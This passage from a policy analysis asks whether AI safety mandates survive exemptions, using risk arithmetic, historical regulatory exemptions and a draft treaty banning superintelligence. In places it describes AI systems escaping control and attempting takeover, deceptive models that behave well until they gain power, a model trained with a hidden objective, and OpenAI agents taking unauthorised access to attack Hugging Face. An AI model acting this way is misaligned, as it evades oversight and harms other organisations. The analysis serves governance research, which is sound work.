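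Independent risks therefore behave much like total effort, because removing a given amount of hazard helps equally whichever developer does it. But no developer can reduce its own hazard below zero, so even if nine developers were perfect, the tenth's 5% risk would remain. Making the rule ten times stricter for the nine would lower the total risk from 9.2% to 5.4%, while ending the exemption without making the rule stricter would lower it to 4.9%.

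Published estimates differ too much to replace these assumptions. The experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* estimated that, if current practices continued, 18 of 24 AI risks each had at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030, but they counted a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers only an irreversible loss of human control, and cites a worked example from the AI Futures Project in which that loss has a 75% probability if development proceeds at full speed.

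### When risky work moves

The exempt developer may not stay at 5%. Customers who want an unrestricted agent could switch to it, and researchers who dislike the rules could go to work there. Suppose this raised its chance of causing a catastrophe to 30%:

1 − (0.995^9 × 0.70) ≈ 0.33

Only about a fifth of the mandate's benefit is left. Measured as hazard, nearly three-quarters of the risk that the mandate removed from the nine developers has moved to the tenth. If all of it had moved, the tenth developer's chance would be 37%, and the total would return to 40%.

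The harm an exemption does therefore depends more on how much dangerous work is done under it than on how many developers it covers. Exempting hundreds of university laboratories that cannot afford to train frontier models may do little harm. An exemption for internal use, however, could do a lot of harm even if no work moved to another company, because a developer could keep its most dangerous model in-house and use it more.

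Banking provides some evidence that regulated work moves to firms the rules don't cover. Greg Buchak and colleagues found that lenders outside the main banking rules nearly doubled their share of new American mortgages between 2007 and 2015, and attributed about 60% of that growth to regulation. Frontier AI development is probably harder to move than mortgage lending, because it needs huge data centres and scarce staff. But a developer that already has both, such as a large foreign laboratory, could take on the work quickly.

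A partial rule can also make products less safe even if no work moves elsewhere. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and specialists who adapt it. If the law sets a weak safety minimum for the specialists alone, the company can spend less on safety because the specialists must make up the difference. In an example with three specialists, two of the three products became less safe than with no regulation. Setting a minimum for both the company and the specialists avoided the problem. The result is mathematical and uses no data from real companies, so it shows that a partial rule can backfire but not how often this happens. Most frontier AI laws avoid this mistake by putting their main duties on the original developer.

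An exemption can also affect the developers who remain covered. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that OpenAI's willingness to adjust its safeguards to competition is a sign that developers will race to the bottom without outside regulation. If the law let the other nine developers relax from 0.5% to 2% in response to a reckless exempt rival, the total would rise to 21% even though the exempt developer stayed at 5%.

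### When developers share a risk

The calculations so far assume that the developers' risks are independent. Suppose instead that they all depend on how hard it is to align the next generation of models, which is unknown. Each developer's precautions are good enough up to some level of difficulty, so if alignment is too hard for the most careful developer's precautions, it is too hard for all the others' too. The chance of a catastrophe is then the riskiest developer's chance of causing one.

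| Situation | Independent risks | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 40% | 5% |
| Mandate covers all ten developers | 5% | 0.5% |
| One developer exempt, still at 5% | 9% | 5% |
| One developer exempt, rising to 30% | 33% | 30% |

In the pure weakest-link case, the developers' disasters share a cause and would coincide, so the total risk before the mandate is lower. But an exemption does much more damage. A single exempt developer with a 5% risk of disaster eliminates the mandate's entire benefit, and if risky work moves to that developer, the world is worse off than with no mandate.

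The truth probably lies between the two columns. In *Weak Links, Good Shots*, Cornes (2007) calls goods "weaker-link" when they depend mostly, but not entirely, on the lowest contribution. AI developers train their models in similar ways and learn from one another's published research, so a hidden flaw in a common method could affect them all. Other failures, such as a badly isolated test environment, are more likely to happen at only one company.

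A mandate can make developers' systems more likely to fail in the same way. If a statute required every developer to use the same alignment technique, or if they all hired the same few verifiers, one mistake could affect the whole industry. Exempting a developer that used a different technique would then do less harm, but only if its technique worked.

### Why one failure might be enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, and that drawing it will almost certainly devastate civilization unless governments have become far better at policing individuals and cooperating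 with one another. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization might cut the risk from a very destructive, easily used technology by only 5% or 10%. The reduction would be small because nobody knows whether it would take one such person or thousands to cause devastation, and halving their number matters only if the number required falls within a narrow range.

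That calculation concerns deliberate destruction, but it also shows how the case for a mandate could weaken as AI spreads. A rule that covers 90% of the developers able to build a dangerous system exempts one developer if there are ten, and a hundred if there are a thousand. If each of those hundred had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 99%.

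Another of Bostrom's examples is closer to misalignment. In 1942 a scientist on the American atomic bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead shown a 1% chance, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Nazi Germany would not wait. An AI developer has a similar reason to continue if a reckless rival is exempt from the mandate. Bostrom argues that extra caution from the first developer to reach a dangerous technology helps little if incautious developers soon follow.

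Even developers who all want the best for humanity could produce a bad outcome. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some action alone, and each will do so only if it seems good for everyone. Their estimates contain random errors, so the most optimistic member decides for all. If each member has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the probability that at least one of *N* members takes it is:

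1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If the harm is as large as the typical error in the estimates, each member has about a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to act. The chance that at least one member acts is about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten. Bostrom and colleagues cite Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, believing that they could do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits, and only one of them had to misjudge the harm for it to happen.

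AI Safety Fundamentals' *Global Vulnerability* applies this reasoning to AI, where a single well-meaning developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe. An exemption could make the problem worse, because developers who think the rules are unnecessary have the most reason to seek one. The exempt developer's risk in the arithmetic might therefore start well above 5%.

These arguments have critics. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in such situations defer more to the group, but *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that they concede history does not support this advice. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson says he has not seen data showing that technology is making it easier for small groups to do great damage, and he warns against designing policy around extreme cases. Both objections have force against a general policy of suppressing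 unusual actions, but less against a rule for a few dangerous ones, because the historical record contains only mistakes that civilization survived.

### Why one failure might not be enough

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a misaligned system could escape its developer and still be stopped. They say the main defences belong outside the model, in secure networks, financial controls and better-protected infrastructure, which would also work against systems the law does not cover.

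Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to notice misaligned systems before trusting them with anything important. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A deceptive system might behave well until it had more power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. Defenders can examine a model's internals, and advances in AI help to detect deception as well as to produce it. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero.

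Layers of defence can greatly reduce the harm from an exemption. Suppose the exempt developer's 30% is the chance that its system tries to seize control, and that three independent layers would each stop nine attempts in ten. Only one attempt in a thousand would succeed, so the chance of a catastrophe from that developer would be 0.03%. But the layers might not be independent. If a system capable enough to get past one layer could get past them all, the chance would be 3%, a hundred times higher.

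Aligned systems could provide some of these layers. Developers who obeyed the mandate could use their models to repair software, watch for intrusions and help shut down a misaligned system. This would let careful developers make up for a careless one, which they cannot do just by making their own models safer. The defense would work best if the aligned systems were at least as capable as the misaligned one and had more computing power. If the developers' models shared a hidden flaw, it would work badly, because the defending systems might be misaligned too.

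A dangerous tool has been turned to defence before. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also written for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have long been able to find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, and for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. Yet the tools became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended against AI today, and most of their examples concern people misusing AI rather than AI systems pursuing their own aims.

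Kapoor and Narayanan also object to relying on restrictions on who can build powerful AI, because society may have no other defences ready if a model leaks or training becomes cheap. This is a strong argument for investing in defence, but it does not show that a mandate with exceptions is worthless. A rule that reduced the number of escapes would leave defenders with fewer to stop. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves support transparency and auditing requirements for developers.

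### What the disagreement depends on

The two sides disagree about how far one misaligned system could get before people stopped it. The July attack on Hugging Face did limited damage, and the victim detected it without OpenAI's help, which supports the case for defences outside the developer. But OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had granted them, so a policy of trusting systems gradually would not have kept them out. The attack also harmed another company, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had expected the costs of lax safety to fall mainly on the places that allow it. One attack is not enough to tell whether defenders are catching up or falling behind. Exemptions will look less dangerous if later systems are stopped sooner despite being more capable, but if those systems spread to other computers before anyone notices, exempting even one developer could defeat the mandate.

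Whether an exception defeats the rule also depends on how quickly exempt developers catch up. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should use the lag to prepare, because publicly available models follow the best ones so closely. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument would see the same short lag as a reason to cover every developer, because caution at the frontier gains so little time. The answer depends on how long preparation takes. If exempt developers are six months behind and hospitals need a year to secure their networks, the hospitals will be exposed for six months.

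The remaining question is whether safety rules slow down the developers who obey them. Abiri argues that they need not, and says companies report that well-designed governance streamlines their work. Companies have some reason to praise their own procedures, though, and any delay depends on the rule. An annual audit need not delay a model, but a mandatory waiting period would. Suppose an exempt developer is six months behind, and a rule delays its competitors by three months with each generation of models. The exempt developer would catch up after two generations, and from then on the most capable system in the world might be one that the mandate did not cover. But if it relies on its competitors' published research, or trains its models on the outputs of theirs, slowing them down would slow it down too.

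## Could a mandate be written to withstand its exceptions?

Legal theory suggests that a mandate with no exceptions is harder to write than it sounds. The record of other safety laws suggests that a more practical aim is to write exceptions that shrink over time.

### Can a rule have no exceptions?

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in his 1991 article "Exceptions" that whether something counts as an exception often depends on how the law is worded. A law could require a safety assessment of every AI model except those trained with 10^26 computing operations or fewer. Or it could require an assessment of every "frontier model" and define that term as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Both laws cover the same models, but the second seems to have no exceptions. Neither would cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

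In *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, Finkelstein (2000) objects that Schauer's argument leaves no room for real exceptions, because it treats each one as a change to the rule. On her view, some exceptions are separate from the rule and leave it unchanged. For example, a legislature can define murder as killing other than in self-defence, or define it as killing and make self-defence a separate defence. The choice can affect who must prove what at trial, because American prosecutors must prove every part of a crime's definition, but a state can require the defendant to prove some separate defences.

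An exemption for AI research raises the same choice. If a law covers only models "not used for research", the regulator has to prove that a model was used for something else. If the law covers every model and makes research a defence, the developer has to prove that the model was for research. Since the developer holds most of the evidence, the law would be much easier to enforce if research were a defence.

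A rule can also have exceptions that nobody has written down. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined someone who promises to visit a friend but then has to look after a person who is dangerously ill. The illness is a good reason to break the promise, but it doesn't mean that promises never bind. Hart wrote that a rule ending with "unless" is "still a rule". Holton (2010), in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, points out that the example concerns morality, not law, and explains how such a rule can bind even if nobody can list all its exceptions. The rule applies unless some further rule and further facts override it, so it still binds anyone who can't point to such a rule and such facts.

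Similar cases arise in law. Endicott (2001), in *Are there any Rules?*, suggests that a driver rushing a dying passenger to hospital can go through a red light without breaking the law, even if lawmakers never considered the case. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, argues against Hart that legal rules need not always be open to such exceptions. If Schauer is right, a legislature could tell courts to apply an alignment mandate exactly as written.

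A mandate with no emergency exception might be unwise. Suppose a cyberattack was shutting down hospitals, and the only model able to stop it had not yet passed its safety assessment. Officials would be under great pressure to allow its use, whatever the law said. An emergency exception with limits would be safer than one that officials made up during the attack.

### How five exemptions fared

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills pests in soil and stored food but damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, rich countries had to phase it out by 2005 except for "critical uses". A country that wanted this exemption had to apply for each use, normally a year at a time. It had to show that there was no workable alternative and that it was trying to develop one. A committee of experts reviewed the applications, and the treaty's members decided how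 much to allow.

The exemption was very large at first. The United States got permission to use about 9,550 tonnes in 2005, more than its limit for the year before the ban, although some of it had to come from existing stocks. By 2016 the amount had fallen to 235 tonnes, and the United States requested no further exemptions after that.

The treaty also exempts methyl bromide used to keep pests out of traded goods. This exemption has no limit, expiry date or yearly approval, and worldwide use under it has stayed around 10,000 tonnes a year since the late 1990s. Importing countries often insist on the treatment, so exporters can switch less freely than farmers. Even so, both exemptions cover the same chemical under the same treaty, so the contrast suggests that regular review matters.

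American fuel-economy rules had the opposite result. In 1975 Congress required carmakers to improve fuel economy but allowed a looser standard for light trucks, which were then mostly work vehicles. From 1996 to 2004 the standards were 27.5 miles per gallon for cars and 20.7 for light trucks. Minivans and sport utility vehicles had to meet only the truck standard, though families used them as cars. Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small hatchback, also counted as a truck because its owner could take out the back seats to make a flat floor. Light trucks grew from about a fifth of new vehicles in 1975 to about half in 2004 and over 60% by 2022.

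This weakened the rule even when neither standard changed. The two standards together require an average of about 25.8 miles per gallon if a fifth of new vehicles are light trucks, but only 23.6 if half are. Light trucks' share also grew because petrol was cheap, many buyers liked bigger vehicles, and a 25% tariff on imported trucks made trucks more profitable for American manufacturers. But the law did not limit how many vehicles could be classed as light trucks, and for several years Congress stopped regulators from tightening the truck standard.

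The Clean Air Act exempted existing power plants from the standards it set for new ones, unless their owners modified them in ways that increased pollution. Lawmakers expected the old plants to wear out and close. Instead, the exemption made them more valuable, because a replacement would need expensive pollution controls. Owners kept repairing their plants and called the work routine maintenance, and regulators had to prove otherwise in court. According to the US Government Accountability Office, units running by 1978 still produced 45% of the country's fossil-fuel electricity in 2010, and 75% of the sulphur dioxide from fossil-fuel plants.

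In 1990 Congress reduced the damage without ending the exemption, by capping the total sulphur dioxide from old and new plants together and letting their owners trade permits to emit it. Power plants' emissions fell from about 16 million tons that year to about 5 million in 2010, partly because of the cap.

In 1976 Congress required makers of the riskiest new medical devices to prove that their devices were safe and effective. But it let them skip this step if a device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, partly so that new companies could compete with established ones. By 1983 nearly 1,000 of about 1,100 high-risk devices introduced since the law passed had avoided a full review. Manufacturers could even compare a new device with one that had skipped the step in the same way. Researchers later traced one metal hip implant, which its maker recalled in 2010, back through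 95 earlier devices.

The exemption grew because it was much easier to use than the main rule. The Supreme Court noted in 1996 that a full review took officials about 1,200 hours on average, and an equivalence review about 20. Each device that used the exemption also gave other manufacturers another device to which they could claim equivalence.

| Exemption | Expiry date | Who had to justify it | Limit on the total | What happened |
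|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | Usually after a year | The country applying | Yes | US amount fell by over 97% in 11 years |
| Methyl bromide, traded goods | None | No approval needed | None | Roughly steady |
| Light trucks | None | Nobody, if the vehicle fitted the definition | None | Grew from a fifth of new vehicles to over 60% |
| Old power plants | None | Regulators had to prove that it had ended | None until the 1990s | Many plants outlived the lawmakers' expectations |
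| Equivalent medical devices | None | The manufacturer, who had to show only similarity | None | Became the usual route |

### Keeping an exemption small

Five cases can't prove which features matter. The critical-use exemption was helped by farmers gradually finding substitutes for methyl bromide, an advantage the others lacked. But the cases suggest some limits a legislature could put on an exemption and show where those limits fail.

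An expiry date requires officials to reconsider an exemption but not to narrow it. Since 1995, American presidents have exempted an air force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, often called Area 51, from any provision of hazardous waste law that would require disclosing classified information. Each exemption lasts a year, and presidents of both parties have routinely renewed it.

Expiry works better if the applicant also has to prove that the exemption is still necessary, but the law must set the right test. Medical device makers had to show that a product was similar to an earlier one, which was much easier than showing that it was safe. An AI law could have the same weakness if it exempted minor updates to a model that had already passed an assessment. If each update improved a dangerous ability by 5%, that ability would be more than two and a half times as strong after 20 updates. The law could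 solve this by requiring developers to compare each update with the last fully assessed version.

A cap on total exempt activity prevents the kind of growth that happened with light trucks. It works best when every unit does similar harm, as each tonne of methyl bromide does regardless of who releases it. It works less well if a single failure could cause a catastrophe, because even one exempt model might cause it.

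Publishing the reasons for a regulator's decisions helps outsiders find mistakes, though often too late. Researchers could trace the hip implant's ancestry partly because the regulator publishes information about its decisions, but they did so only after the recall.

A law can also exempt an organisation from disclosure while still holding it to the safety duty. The Groom Lake exemption does this, because the air force must still follow waste disposal rules. But when workers sued, alleging that the air force had burned toxic waste in open pits, the courts dismissed the case because the evidence was secret. An inspector must therefore be able to check whether an organisation is meeting its duty when the public can't.

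### An exemption for internal research

If a law required developers to pass an outside assessment before using a frontier model internally, it would need an exemption for some research. For example, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective to find out whether auditors could detect it. That model should have failed any alignment assessment, so a law without an exemption would have banned a useful experiment.

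Lawmakers might write, "This Act does not apply to models used for internal research." A developer could then describe almost anything as research, including the work of a model that writes code for its successor. The July test in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face would also be exempt. A better clause would include all five limits:

| Limit | What the law could require | Remaining weakness |
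|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The exemption covers one model and one project for six months | The regulator may renew it out of habit |
| Burden of proof | The developer shows that a model which has passed an assessment would not do | Officials may know too little to disagree |
| Cap | All exempt work uses at most 2% of the developer's computing power | The same computing power achieves more each year |
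| Published reasons | The regulator explains each exemption and publishes the total computing power used | Trade secrets may keep the explanation vague |
| Continuing safety duties | The developer still isolates and monitors the model and reports incidents | Someone has to inspect a secret project |

The cap would stop a developer from running most of its business under the exemption, but it would loosen over time. If training kept getting about three times as efficient each year and a developer's total computing power doubled each year, the same 2% would allow about six times as much training after one year and about 36 times as much after two. The regulator would therefore need the power to lower the cap.

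The law would also have to specify what happens if an exemption expires before the regulator has decided whether to renew it. Under European rules on hazardous substances in electrical goods, an exemption continues while officials consider an application to renew it. Some exemptions for mercury in lamps were due to expire in 2016 but lasted into the 2020s because the European Commission took years to decide. If an AI exemption lapsed instead, the developer would have a reason to apply early and answer questions quickly, but a slow regulator could stop valuable safety research.

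One solution is to let small experiments begin without approval. The Montreal Protocol lets a country use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency if it notifies the treaty's secretariat, and the members review the case afterwards. An AI law could similarly let researchers start work with an isolated, offline model as soon as they told the regulator.

The continuing safety duties are probably the most important limit, because they would still apply even if the regulator granted an exemption by mistake. OpenAI could have received permission for its July test, but it would still have had to isolate and monitor the models, so its failure to contain them could have broken the law.

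### Bans meant to be absolute

A ban on superintelligence has to say which related activities remain legal, and this choice can determine whether the ban works. That is true even of an absolute ban, which might seem to need no exemptions because its supporters think nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but allows work with dangerous microbes for protective or other peaceful purposes. It sets no numerical limit on this work and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, partly under cover of civilian research. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also allows protective research, but it limits each country to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals and sends inspectors. Its members have destroyed all of the roughly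 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they declared. Even so, Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), governance researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted a similar treaty for AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, and define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can safely test for that ability, the treaty would restrict the computing power and research that might lead to it.

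It would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 operations, which is a hundredth of the threshold in American laws and less than several existing models needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using existing models but could not train them much further. Owners would have to use a facility monitored by inspectors to house any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

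Several of the draft's provisions resemble the limits on exemptions described above. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the training thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Anyone who exceeded the limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The two governments could cap the world's production of AI chips. Military and intelligence data centres could receive less intrusive inspections but would have to obey the same ban.

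The draft is much looser about the activities it permits. The technical body could allow otherwise banned training for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medicine and anything else its head "deemed safe". These permissions would have no expiry date or overall cap, and nobody would have to publish the reasons for them. The United States and China could each veto any permission, which would probably stop either from gaining an obvious advantage. But they might also agree to approve each other's projects, which an expiry date and a cap would make harder.

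The draft also bans some research, because better algorithms could produce dangerous systems with less computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which may be few enough for governments to interview them and keep track of where they work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also considers it relevant that experts are rare and that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. But it expects AI systems to automate much of this research, and interviews would then reveal less. A research ban might also face a First Amendment challenge. An American law already makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional.

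### Finding hidden chips

The treaty would depend on knowing where the world's AI chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*. They think governments could track new chips, because so few companies can make them, and could stop the misuse of monitored chips, by cutting off the power if necessary. They expect enforcement to fail first at finding existing chips that someone has hidden.

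Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others but might leave about a million unaccounted for. Large data centres are easy to see from space because they need so much cooling equipment. In one test, software examining satellite images found every data centre using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones.

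Even a small hidden cluster could break the treaty's limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. The table extends this to larger clusters, assuming that they are equally efficient:

| Cluster size, in H100s | How easy it is to find | Time to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | The draft does not require monitoring | 2 years | 200 years |
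| 1,000 | Resembles an ordinary commercial building | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Usually visible, unless someone conceals it | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide, but not impossible | 3 hours | 12 days |

A cluster of 10,000 chips that satellites had missed could therefore train a model at the American frontier threshold in about four months. The owner would also need skilled staff, any of whom might tell the authorities, and the draft offers informants protection and asylum. But a secret training run leaves no trace in the air, as violations of the Montreal Protocol did. In 2018 scientists noticed from air measurements that someone was illegally producing a banned chemical, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

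Cheating could also become more tempting the longer a pause lasted. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop improving their AI systems but keep accumulating chips, so a country that cheats later can make faster progress. If the follower cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's paused systems. If it cheated two years later, it would need less than six. The leader would then have less time to detect the cheating and respond, so deterring it would require more monitoring.

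In Gan's main example, the agreement lasts about 19 months before this monitoring becomes too expensive. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable. These figures are illustrations, not predictions for a real agreement, because Gan assumes values for what each country would gain and assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The MIRI draft's cap on chip production could slow that growth. Without a similar measure, a plan such as the AI Futures Project's five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring.

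### States that refuse

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country might take a couple of years. The treaty would therefore need to include nearly every country that can build advanced AI.

The Montreal Protocol shows that a treaty can attract reluctant members. It restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, and gave poorer members money and extra time to comply. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The MIRI draft would similarly let members buy AI chips and usually deny them to everyone else. But refrigerator makers had substitutes for the banned chemicals, whereas a government that wants superintelligence for military power may not accept a substitute.

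The draft treaty allows sanctions against countries that continued and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attacks on data centres. An attacking state would have to explain its reasons publicly and say what would make it stop. Members would agree not to retaliate, but a country outside the treaty would have made no such promise. Many international lawyers would also reject the draft's claim that self-defence can justify an attack before a threat is imminent.

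The record of nuclear enforcement is mixed. The United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iran's centrifuges with a computer virus around 2010, and both bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, then tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions have not made it give up its weapons. Attacking a small country's data centre might work, but attacking a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent.

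The treaty would be hardest to enforce against its two leaders, the United States and China. Both would have to approve any surprise inspection of a suspected site, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft bases this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. Adopting that rule would remove the veto, but the two governments might then refuse to join.

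The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country use its own spies and satellites. If one caught the other cheating, though, its main response would be to resume its own AI development. The threat of a renewed race might be enough to keep both countries in the agreement.

A country could also leave openly. The draft requires a year's notice, during which the country must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply.

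### Who would control the enforcers?

A treaty strong enough to stop superintelligence would give a few officials a great deal of power. The United States and China could amend it without the consent of other members, even though those members would depend on it for their chips. The two countries could also allow their own projects to exceed the limits. At home, a government could use its records of AI researchers to watch or punish critics.

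Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers but argue that the present course is more dangerous. They think that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They would limit abuse by defining the treaty's powers narrowly, requiring transparency and making the two leading governments check each other.

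This is a serious reply if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, the treaty would create new surveillance long before the danger it is meant to prevent might arise. The two governments would also be poor checks on each other where their interests agreed, for example in keeping smaller countries dependent on them.

Other members could have more control if the treaty expired every few years unless most of them voted to renew it. But if negotiators missed the deadline, the ban would lapse and everyone would be free to start racing again. An expiry date on an exemption has the opposite effect, because missing the deadline makes the rule stricter.
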